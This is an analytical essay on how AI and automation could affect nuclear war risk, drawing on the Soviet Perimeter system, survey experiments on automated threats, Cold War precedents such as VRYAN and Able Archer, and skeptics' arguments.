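The economist Thomas Schelling proposed giving up some control to make a threat credible. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both, until the other gives in. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because only the other driver can then swerve. A computer set to retaliate automatically could make a nuclear threat credible in the same way, because fear of what follows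 a launch would not stop it.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a computer-controlled doomsday machine that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union committed some forbidden act. Kahn thought it would be a frightening and persuasive deterrent, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure would kill everyone.

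A commitment of this kind also has to be visible to the enemy. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when a rogue American general attacks. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software is hard to demonstrate to an enemy. A state that automates its launch and cannot prove it has given up control over the decision without being able to convince the enemy that it has done so.

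### What the Soviet Union built

The closest real system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War and which many people call Dead Hand. Most accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. Leaders switch the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the military's General Staff.
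4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Accounts conflict on how automatic the Soviet Perimeter system was. Some former Soviet officials told interviewers that the country studied or developed a "dead hand" but never put one into service, though they may have meant a version with no people in it. Others confirmed that Perimeter was in service but were vague about what its officers had to do. Horowitz later described the system itself as firing the rockets. Lowther and McGiffin cite the journalist David Hoffman's description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once leaders had given the order.

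New reporting has revived the argument. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes an investigation by three news outlets into a command bunker that Russia has greatly expanded under a mountain in the Urals. *Russia Has Modernized the “Perimeter” Nuclear Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reports that the investigation found records of large deliveries of building materials between 2018 and 2024. It also quotes an outside expert who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities.

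Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replies that Russia never deactivated the system and that nothing suggests the upgrade changed how it works. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, considers it normal to have a command system that can survive an attack, and not a sign of paranoia. However, Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernized system can proceed without the final human decision once leaders have activated it in a certain mode. That would be a major change, but the claim rests on one person's account, relayed by an exiled opponent of the Kremlin. Records of building materials cannot settle the question because they contain no information about the software.

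The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. Former officers explained that its purpose was to influence their own leaders. A Soviet leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching before his missiles were destroyed. This is a better argument for automatic retaliation than Lowther and McGiffin's, because such a system would make accidental war less likely as well as deliberate war. Russian media now publicize the system. In Tyulyubaeva (2026), *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of the Russian “Perimeter” System*, a military commentator promises that no enemy will escape retaliation by paralyzing Russia's leaders.

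According to most accounts, Perimeter also requires nuclear explosions on the country's own soil before it acts. Sunlight on clouds, which caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite warning system in 1983, therefore could not have set it off. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin propose would have to act while missiles were still in the air, using the kind of warning that has produced false alarms before.

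### Testing the threat on legislators and citizens

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO ally, in 2030. President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons.

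Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. In one form of the threat, people would still decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Each citizen read one form of the threat, and the legislators read both in random order.

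In the first survey of citizens, Schwartz and Horowitz stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that line from the two later surveys to make the test harder. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the explicit threat under human control.

| | Citizens, 2023 | Citizens, 2024 | Legislators, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
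| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% vs. 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% vs. 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20 percent of citizens strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or how much citizens supported military spending or nuclear disarmament.

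Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. Among the legislators, replacing the vague warning with the automated threat raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. About two-thirds of that increase came from mentioning nuclear weapons at all. In the first survey of citizens, an explicit threat of either kind raised the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35 to 56 percent, and lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent.

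Automation made the legislators more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) put the gain in credibility among the public at over 13 points, a figure that probably comes from the larger survey. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear use. They also warn NATO countries against it, because malfunctions, hacking and misplaced trust in computers could be catastrophic. They favor a binding international ban but doubt that anyone could verify it.

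### From a survey to a crisis

Legislators are a better sample than students or the general public, but few of them would advise a prime minister in a nuclear crisis. They answered without classified briefings or talks with allies, and they risked nothing by answering. A real cabinet might be more frightened than they were, or more determined not to reward an invasion.

The survey also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting anyone to believe it. A real government would have to judge whether the system existed, whether it was on and whether Putin could still switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be unlikely to share the system's source code and would have reason to bluff. They argue that a threat can work without being fully believed, which seems right, but a doubtful threat would probably sway fewer people than a confirmed one.

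The scenario tested whether automation could help Russia keep what it had seized, so it provides little evidence for or against Lowther and McGiffin's claim that automation would deter a surprise attack on the country that adopts it.

Even a threat that works more often can make nuclear war more likely. Let b be the chance that NATO backs down and l the chance that Russia launches if it does not:

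P(nuclear use) = (1 − b) × l

Suppose that under human control there is a 50 percent chance that NATO backs down and a 40 percent chance of a nuclear launch if it intervenes. The chance of nuclear use is then 20 percent. If automation makes NATO nine points more likely to back down but makes a launch certain if it intervenes, the chance of nuclear use rises to 41 percent. NATO would have to back down 80 percent of the time to bring the risk back to 20 percent. The 50 percent is invented, but the other starting figures are close to the legislators' answers.

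### When the rival misreads the line

The calculation depends on NATO knowing exactly where the line is. A computer might also mistake a reconnaissance flight for a strike mission, or attribute someone else's missile to NATO. An automatic system would then launch before anyone could ask what had happened. The result would be an inadvertent war, even though both sides wanted the threat to prevent one.

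Leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation, so they would probably want an off switch. Having one would reduce this danger but also weaken the threat, since the rival could hope the leader would use it. By most accounts, even Perimeter, which was designed for use after the country's leaders were dead, left the last step to officers.

Automatic retaliation might also make a first strike more likely if a rival thought it could disable the system by hacking it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider and colleagues in which some teams could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

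### A small chance every year

If a system has a constant chance m of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)ᵀ

The chance over 50 years is about 5 percent if m is 0.1 percent a year, and about 40 percent if m is 1 percent a year. Nobody knows the value of m for any such system.

Against this, a supporter can set the attacks that automation would deter. If a is the yearly chance of a surprise attack without automation, and d is the share of those attacks that automation would prevent, it lowers the risk of war only when:

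m < a × d

Suppose the chance of attack is 0.1 percent a year and automation would prevent half of those attacks. It would then prevent an average of one attack every 2,000 years, so mistaken launches would have to be no more frequent than that. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from experience alone would take about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Engineers could simulate thousands of years much faster, but the simulations would include only the failures they had thought of.

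A government that puts the chance of attack at 1 percent a year could accept ten times as many mistakes. But if a country has submarines safely at sea, automatic retaliation probably adds almost no deterrence, because an attacker already expects retaliation.

The risk also depends on how long the system stays on. If leaders switched it on for two weeks every ten years, it would be active only about 0.4 percent of the time. The risk would not fall quite that far, because strange sensor readings and broken communications are more likely in a crisis. But a system that guards against a surprise attack has to stay on permanently.

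### Who would be tempted

States that doubt their second-strike capability have the most to gain from automatic retaliation. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan, and thinks Russia's weaker conventional forces may also make it more willing to take risks with automation. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system, although this could mean that officers would follow standing orders, not that a machine would launch the strike. Schwartz and Horowitz say that a government losing a conventional war might also automate as a last gamble.

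Rulers who distrust their own officers have a different motive for automating retaliation, because an officer might refuse to launch or use control of the weapons in a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a ruler could use automation to keep nuclear forces in the hands of a few loyal people. Schwartz and Horowitz think rivals may find an automated threat more believable when it comes from an autocrat known to distrust the military.

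A ruler who fears that officers might refuse a launch order could automate only the steps that follow the order. This would remove those officers, and the ruler would still decide when to launch. Horowitz acknowledges that autocrats who want to centralize power could at first be wary of giving any of it to a machine. They would also have to trust the engineers who wrote the software.

There is little historical evidence on regime type. The Soviet Union is the only state known to have built anything like a dead hand. It was both an autocracy and afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike, so its example cannot show which factor mattered more.

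## What happened when earlier technologies entered nuclear forces?

It is too early to check most forecasts about AI in nuclear forces, but people made similar forecasts about earlier technologies, and most of those have had decades to come true.

| Technology | What supporters or forecasters expected | What followed | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines, from 1960 | A force that could survive any surprise attack | True for the United States, less so for the Soviet Union | Better first-strike stability |
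| Reconnaissance satellites, from 1960 | A view inside closed countries | Fear of a "missile gap" faded, and treaties became easier to check | Better arms-race stability |
| Multiple warheads, from 1970 | A cheap way to overwhelm missile defenses | Strategic arsenals more than doubled, and silos became tempting targets | Worse on all three counts |
| Missile defense, from the 1960s | Protection from attack | Small defenses and large countermeasures | Worse arms-race stability |
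| Electronic locks, from 1962 | Fewer unauthorized launches | More central control, with some risk of delay | Better crisis stability |
| Computerized warning, from the late 1950s | Earlier and surer warning | More minutes, and new kinds of false alarm | Mixed |
| Cyber operations, from the 1990s | Sudden, crippling attacks | Spying and costly sabotage | Little visible change so far |

### Verdicts that changed

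American missile submarines were purely stabilizing for about thirty years after 1960, because their missiles could hit cities but were too inaccurate to destroy hardened silos. This made them useful for retaliation but not for a disarming strike. In 1990, the Navy deployed the Trident D-5, which was accurate enough to destroy silos. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) describes how Soviet officials had worried about the D-5 years earlier, because its accuracy suggested that it was meant for Soviet weapons and command posts.

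The Soviet Union got less from its own submarines. In the early 1980s, only 15 to 18 percent of them were on patrol or on their way to patrol areas, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House. Soviet spies had also learned how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines. Longer-range missiles later helped because submarines could fire them from closer to Soviet shores, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* explained at the time.

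Satellites brought an early and clear benefit. In 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than many had feared. The same photographs also showed targeters where silos were, which mattered more as missiles became more accurate.

Putting multiple warheads on each missile made striking first more attractive. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything can hit only 50 silos. With ten per missile, it can hit all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. The United States wanted multiple warheads partly to get past Soviet missile defenses. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defenses, but they kept adding warheads.

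Missile defense caused alarm long before it could work. President Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 and thought it might take twenty years or more. Soviet-bloc leaders nevertheless feared that accurate American missiles would destroy most of their weapons and that the defenses would stop the rest. More than forty years later, the United States has only a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles. Geist and Lohn cite missile defense as proof that a technology can drive an arms race even if it isn't viable.

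President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. Some officers feared that the locks would delay a launch in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros into the 1970s. The Air Force denies this. In the Soviet Union, only the top leaders could release the codes that unlocked strategic missiles. The advisory board concluded that if those leaders failed to act, the arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless." Tight control made an unauthorized launch less likely, but it also gave an enemy more reason to kill the leaders, a weakness that Perimeter later addressed.

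Before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983, when the satellites also produced the false alarm that Petrov dismissed. Then the United States began putting Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations left Moscow only eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources credited the missile with a range of 2,500 kilometers, but its true range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

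### The computer that measured Soviet weakness

The VRYAN program is the closest precedent for using AI to warn of a coming war. Its name, often shortened to RYAN, comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack." The name refers to both a computer model and a spying campaign, which many accounts treat as one thing.

According to the advisory board, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using the model in 1979. About 200 employees fed it data on 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model rated Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100. The KGB's experts thought 60 was safe and 70 comfortable, while anything below 40 would leave the Soviet Union dangerously inferior and might tempt the United States to attack. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the small group that ran the country, reportedly received results every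 month.

The spying campaign began in 1981. KGB officers abroad looked for signs that Western governments were preparing to attack, and the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs they were to watch for. The KGB eventually had 292 indicators, including full parking lots at the White House, blood drives, and the mass slaughter of cattle. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers had to send alarming reports even when they did not believe them.

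*Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (2021), an essay that uses the episode as a warning about AI, treats the 292 indicators as part of the 40,000 factors. The evidence for this link is weak. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, includes translated East German and KGB files that mention plans to process the indicators by computer, along with software problems that were apparently never solved. Fischer found no sign that the services had weighted the indicators numerically, or that any particular number of them would have counted as a warning of attack. Miles adds that the list was not final until 1986. It therefore seems likely that the balance-of-power model was running in 1983 while the system for analyzing indicators was still a research project.

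The model also had a flaw that better computers would not have fixed. It reportedly used the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. But a country with a weaker economy can still deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. American analysts who tried to approximate the model estimated that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about 1,500 of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required, which would still be enough to destroy every large American city. Anyone who builds an AI system to warn of war must also choose what to measure, and could choose just as badly.

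It is hard to say how much any of this influenced Soviet leaders. The advisory board suspected that they found a number persuasive because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, but it called the model's effect on the Politburo "not clear." Its report is also heavily censored. One sentence mentions a Soviet attack within weeks if the score fell below 40, but part of the sentence is blacked out, and the missing words could change its meaning entirely. Many insiders were skeptical. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, called the indicator work a burdensome waste of time, and a senior Soviet official pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese for a nuclear attack.

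### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in their annual exercise, Able Archer 83. This time, they used new message formats and moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to raise the American alert level in response. He later wrote that the Soviet preparations had included steps toward the immediate use of nuclear weapons. After his account became public, Jones and Hoffman (2021), in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets*, reported that Soviet fighter-bombers had been loaded with nuclear bombs and kept on 24-hour alert. Miles (2021),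 in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied that nobody had proved the weapons were live.

The larger dispute is about what Soviet leaders believed. The advisory board, after more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried by the exercise. Miles relies more on Soviet-bloc archives and interviews, and has several strong pieces of evidence against a near-war:

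- East German officers knew the script in advance and did not think it reflected NATO's real intentions.
- The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely.
- The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters.

On the other side, the National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) presents Soviet documents in which worry about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the fall of 1983. A Soviet military journal also published a complaint in February 1984 that NATO's exercises were hard to tell from real preparations for aggression. But fearing war in general is different from believing that this exercise was an attack.

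Miles makes the stronger case about the leaders, but KGB archives remain closed and Moscow did not tell its allies everything. The American record has also become less complete. The National Security Archive reported in 2025 that the State Department had quietly deleted 15 pages on the exercise, including Perroots's account, from its official history.

There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first, or that VRYAN's software caused the alert, so the episode is a poor example of a computer nearly starting a war. The more plausible danger is that each side's precautions could have frightened the other. The advisory board noted that the officers running the exercise had no guidance on how to interpret the Soviet alert and acted correctly "out of instinct." Software that recommended matching every alert could have increased the danger.

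### An early attempt to target mobile missiles

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), a late-1980s American project to plan attacks on Soviet mobile missiles, is the closest precedent for using AI in a first strike. It relied on expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists. These systems would not have controlled any weapons. According to Geist and Lohn, SAPE was one of a group of planned systems that together would have seriously threatened the Soviet arsenal.

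Little else about it is public. Geist and Lohn draw partly on Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the Pentagon's main AI program from 1983 to 1993. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) links that program to early-1980s optimism about computers solving military problems.

SAPE would have automated the planning of strikes, but not the harder task of finding targets. A plan is useless without a target, as the hunt for Iraq's launchers showed in 1991. Because the Soviet Union collapsed that same year, before the B-2 bomber had entered service, SAPE's failure to change the nuclear balance is weak evidence about whether the idea could have worked. There is also no public evidence that Soviet leaders knew about SAPE, so it cannot show how a rival would react.

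Interest in SAPE's goals continued after the project ended. The *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002), a Pentagon budget paper, describes continuing work to build adaptive planning into the American system for strategic war plans. It does not mention SAPE, but it suggests that such ideas become routine slowly. By 2020, according to FPRI, the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on hunting for mobile missiles, so it would have been premature to dismiss the idea in 1995.

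### The cyber war that has not come

In 2012 US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that could derail trains and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Nuclear specialists worried that hackers might blind warning systems or block launch orders.

The attacks since then have been serious but much more limited. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran eventually replaced. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. The NotPetya malware caused billions of dollars of damage around the world in 2017. As Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting. No publicly known cyberattack has disabled a country's nuclear forces.

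The forecasters correctly predicted sabotage, but the sudden strategic defeat they also predicted has not happened so far. Preparing a precise attack on one particular network can take months, and the attacker can't be sure that it will work or that the damage will last. This record is limited as evidence because a state that had broken into a rival's nuclear network would keep it secret, and because most of these attacks happened before hackers had capable AI to help them.

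### What decided the outcomes

The best predictor of whether a technology raised or lowered the risk of nuclear war was whether it threatened or protected the ability to retaliate. Submarines and multiple warheads both increased the number of weapons that could reach an enemy, but submarines lowered the risk by protecting retaliatory forces, while multiple warheads raised it by threatening them. For the same reason, submarines were judged less favorably once their missiles could destroy silos.

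Rivals also reacted to what they could see. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, so planners had to guess how many each missile carried. The mistake about the Pershing II's range shows that a wrong guess can create fear.

Governments had time to respond to technologies that arrived slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses before either had built many, but they did not limit missiles with multiple warheads until both had deployed thousands of those warheads. A 1993 treaty to ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads never took effect.

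How much harm a mistake could do depended on a country's nuclear doctrine. Soviet military writers put great value on launching the first massed strike, and the advisory board thought this made misperception especially dangerous. The same pessimistic computer model would matter less in a country that planned to absorb an attack before responding.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The older technologies each had a fairly narrow purpose, so it makes sense to ask whether submarines, for example, were stabilizing. AI has many purposes, and a good outcome in one, such as warning, doesn't guarantee a good outcome in another, such as finding an enemy's missiles.

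Governments also paid for most of the older systems and could trade them away in negotiations. Private companies now drive progress in AI, mainly to serve civilian customers, so a treaty between two militaries would not stop them. But rivals can try many of the same commercial models themselves, so they may be less likely to fear that the other side has a huge secret lead.

AI also changes much faster. American submarines took about thirty years to become a serious threat to silos, while a new AI model can replace an old one within months.

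AI is more difficult to inspect than earlier technologies, and this difference is the hardest to overcome. Under later arms treaties, inspectors could look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads. A neural network has nothing comparable to count, so a government that wanted to reassure a rival about its AI might not know what to show.

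## Why do some analysts expect AI to make little difference?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin concluded that most works on the subject published since 2022 expected AI to do harm, leaving aside articles from the American military and those on arms control. He searched for these works with a chatbot in February 2025, and it found several hundred.

A smaller group doubts that AI will change the risk of nuclear war much. Geist and Lohn called RAND workshop participants who held roughly this view "Complacents." Hardly anyone defends this view in full. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) dismisses the fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons, but argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms races, misjudgments and faster weapons. Horowitz sets out the skeptical case without fully endorsing it. The best version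 therefore combines arguments from people who would each reject part of it.

### Political disputes cause wars

States fight over issues such as territory and survival, and better software doesn't create those disputes. In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) argues from research on the causes of war that military technology does not by itself determine whether a war starts, escalates or ends. He uses the bargaining model, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal that would have left both sides better off.

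Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory worth 100 points. A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 points to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70. If AI raised A's chance to 65 percent and both sides knew it, the range would move to between 55 and 75. B might have to give up a little more, but neither side would have a reason to fight. An all-out nuclear war would destroy so much that the range of acceptable deals would be far wider, so a modest change in military power should matter even less.

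In the same model, AI could cause a war. Suppose AI secretly raises A's chance of winning to 85 percent. A will accept nothing below 75, while B, which still puts A's chance at 60 percent, will offer no more than 70. Lindsay points out that many military uses of AI depend on secrecy and surprise, so A cannot prove its new strength without helping B counter it. AI could also reduce the expected losses from fighting by replacing soldiers with machines, which would narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

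Bad political relations, like those today, can also magnify the effect of AI's flaws. Suppose two nuclear powers have a 2 percent chance of a serious crisis each year, and 5 percent of crises end in nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war is then 0.1 percent a year. If relations worsen and crises become five times as likely, the risk rises to 0.5 percent. If AI instead raises the share of crises that end in war from 5 to 6 percent, the risk rises only to 0.12 percent. The skeptics are right that politics matters far more in this example. But if both happen, the risk is 0.6 percent, so AI adds 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.02.

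### A few surviving weapons are enough

China deters the United States even though, by AI Frontiers' count, it has about 600 warheads and the United States has 3,700. If the prospect of losing a few cities is enough to deter an attack, it makes little difference whether AI helps an attacker destroy half of a rival's missiles or nearly all of them. Horowitz argues that an attacker would probably hesitate to strike moving launchers because so much could go wrong.

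This argument is persuasive for a leader calmly considering whether to start a war, but less so for one who believes a nuclear war has already begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford (2026), a former American arms control official, explains that at that point each side pursues "damage limitation". It tries to destroy as many of the enemy's weapons as it can, because being hit by some of them is better than being hit by all of them. Ford thinks even fully autonomous AI might make sense for this, because speed would matter more than almost anything else. AI that could destroy most of a rival's missiles might therefore tempt nobody to start a war, but it might make a leader's mistaken belief that one had started much more dangerous.

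The argument also depends on the defender feeling safe. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) suggests that North Korea might build more launchers if American analysts used AI to predict where its existing ones were. It could do so even if enough of the existing launchers would survive an attack.

### Militaries want weapons that work

Horowitz argues that many warnings about AI assume militaries will act against their own interests. Modern militaries test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the United States. Commanders also want full control over their most destructive weapons.

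Nuclear forces are especially conservative about adopting new technology. In *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability* (2018), Boulanin noted that the American military reportedly still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations. He expected that states would have to solve some difficult testing problems before they could certify machine learning for nuclear use.

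Realistic tests of AI for nuclear war may be impossible. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) describes how David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for President Reagan's missile defense program. Parnas argued that programmers had to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and that the enemy could change both on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable only after people fix it in the field. For example, programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. Missile defense software would have to work the first time, because a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to fix it.

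Lindsay thinks modern AI has a similar problem. It works well for companies that have plenty of representative data and know what they want, but militaries at war seldom have either advantage. He expects military AI to disappoint, as he says it has for more than 50 years. Horowitz connects this argument to the work of Joshua Rovner, who also studies the gap between what people expect of a technology and what militaries do with it. *Warfighting in Cyberspace* (Rovner 2021) describes the American habit of seeking a quick victory by blinding the enemy's intelligence and command systems. The paper is about cyber operations, but the same habit could lead officers to expect too much of AI.

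Experience with other new weapons offers the skeptics some support. An article in Texas National Security Review's *Roundtables* examines Russia's use of hypersonic missiles, ballistic missiles and glide bombs in Ukraine. It finds that people soon come to see supposedly revolutionary weapons as a normal part of war, and advises analysts to moderate their expectations.

But militaries sometimes buy systems that don't work. Parnas complained that some people knew nobody could build the missile defense software, yet wanted to continue the project because it might pay for good research. Lindsay himself writes that contractors and military services have incentives to oversell AI. Software that nobody can test properly is dangerous if anyone relies on it. Horowitz recalls that in 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defense system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly attacks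 on friendly aircraft. AI that doesn't work as promised could likewise cause an accident instead of being canceled.

Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when an algorithm is good enough to attract enthusiasm but still unreliable. Militaries would be less likely to deploy AI if it improved very slowly, and accidents would become less likely if it improved very fast.

### Is adoption still slow?

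Militaries are adopting AI quickly outside nuclear forces. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, using AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and plan strikes. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" force, according to Quaranto. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, leading advocates of treating AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread gradually because institutions are cautious. According to a 2026 reply in Lawfare, military AI is not following the private sector's pattern.

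Lindsay's 2023 joke that war at machine speed would always be ten years away now looks wrong. AI Frontiers cites a military analysis of the Iran war that described a "90-second war," repeated over several months, in which American drones tried to find hidden missiles and drones before Iran could fire them.

The skeptics have better evidence about nuclear forces themselves. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study cannot rule out secret projects, but it suggests that using AI in nuclear decisions is not a priority for China's military. Better models have not removed the testing problem.

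Even so, the Arms Control Association expects AI to enter nuclear command systems over the next decade. Caution about nuclear equipment also offers limited protection when those systems draw information from parts of the military that are adopting AI as fast as they can.

### Leaders will not give up the decision

AI Frontiers argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, or even choose a Supreme Court justice. Biden and Xi could easily agree on human control because neither would have considered anything else. Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear attacks. It helps them find and hit thousands of small, moving targets, while nuclear plans mostly cover large targets that planners have already chosen.

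Ford largely agrees, though he mentions Russia's Perimeter system as a possible exception and wouldn't rule out North Korea.

The skeptics are probably right about this, but it proves less than it seems to, because a confident president depends on the warning system as much as a timid one does. A president can judge a Supreme Court nominee from experience and conversation, but has no personal knowledge of what a satellite has detected.

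People can also keep the final say without using it carefully. Ford cites a press account of operators approving the conclusions of Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, in rapid succession. The software reportedly lets one person approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he cannot tell from outside whether the operators were careless or just better informed.

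He also thinks AI could improve a president's decision during an attack. It could help design an option outside the prepared plans, such as one that spared certain targets, and estimate how many civilians the option would kill. AI could therefore greatly change a nuclear decision, for better or worse, even if a person still made it.

### When a small change matters

Even if AI changes the risk only slightly, the change may not be negligible. The average number of extra deaths each year is:

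extra deaths = change in yearly probability × deaths in a nuclear war

If AI raised the risk of nuclear war from 1 percent a year to 1.01 percent, and such a war would kill 100 million people, AI would cause an average of 10,000 extra deaths a year (0.0001 × 100 million). By comparison, airline crashes usually kill a few hundred people a year worldwide, and governments regulate airlines strictly. If AI instead lowered the risk by the same amount, it would save an average of 10,000 lives a year.

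The skeptics' best reply is that time and money are limited, and other measures may reduce the risk much more. In Barrett and colleagues' model, having each country keep its missile submarines away from the other's coasts lowered the median risk by 0.6 percentage points a year, 60 times the change in this example. AI Frontiers similarly argues for limiting hypersonic weapons, which reduce the time leaders have to decide, before addressing AI that launches missiles.

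### Little, offsetting or unknown

An analyst who sees no clear reason to expect AI to raise or lower the total risk could hold any of the views in this table. The figures are invented.

| View | What happens to a risk of 1 percent a year | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | It stays between 0.99 and 1.01 percent | Work on other dangers |
| Offsetting effects | Deliberate war falls by 0.2 points and accidental war rises by 0.2 | Keep the uses that lower the risk and drop the others |
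| Unknown effect | It could end up anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percent | Gather evidence and avoid changes that are hard to reverse |

If some uses of AI raise the risk of nuclear war and others lower it by a similar amount, a government that concluded AI has little effect would do nothing, when it might have cut the total risk by a fifth by choosing its uses of AI carefully.

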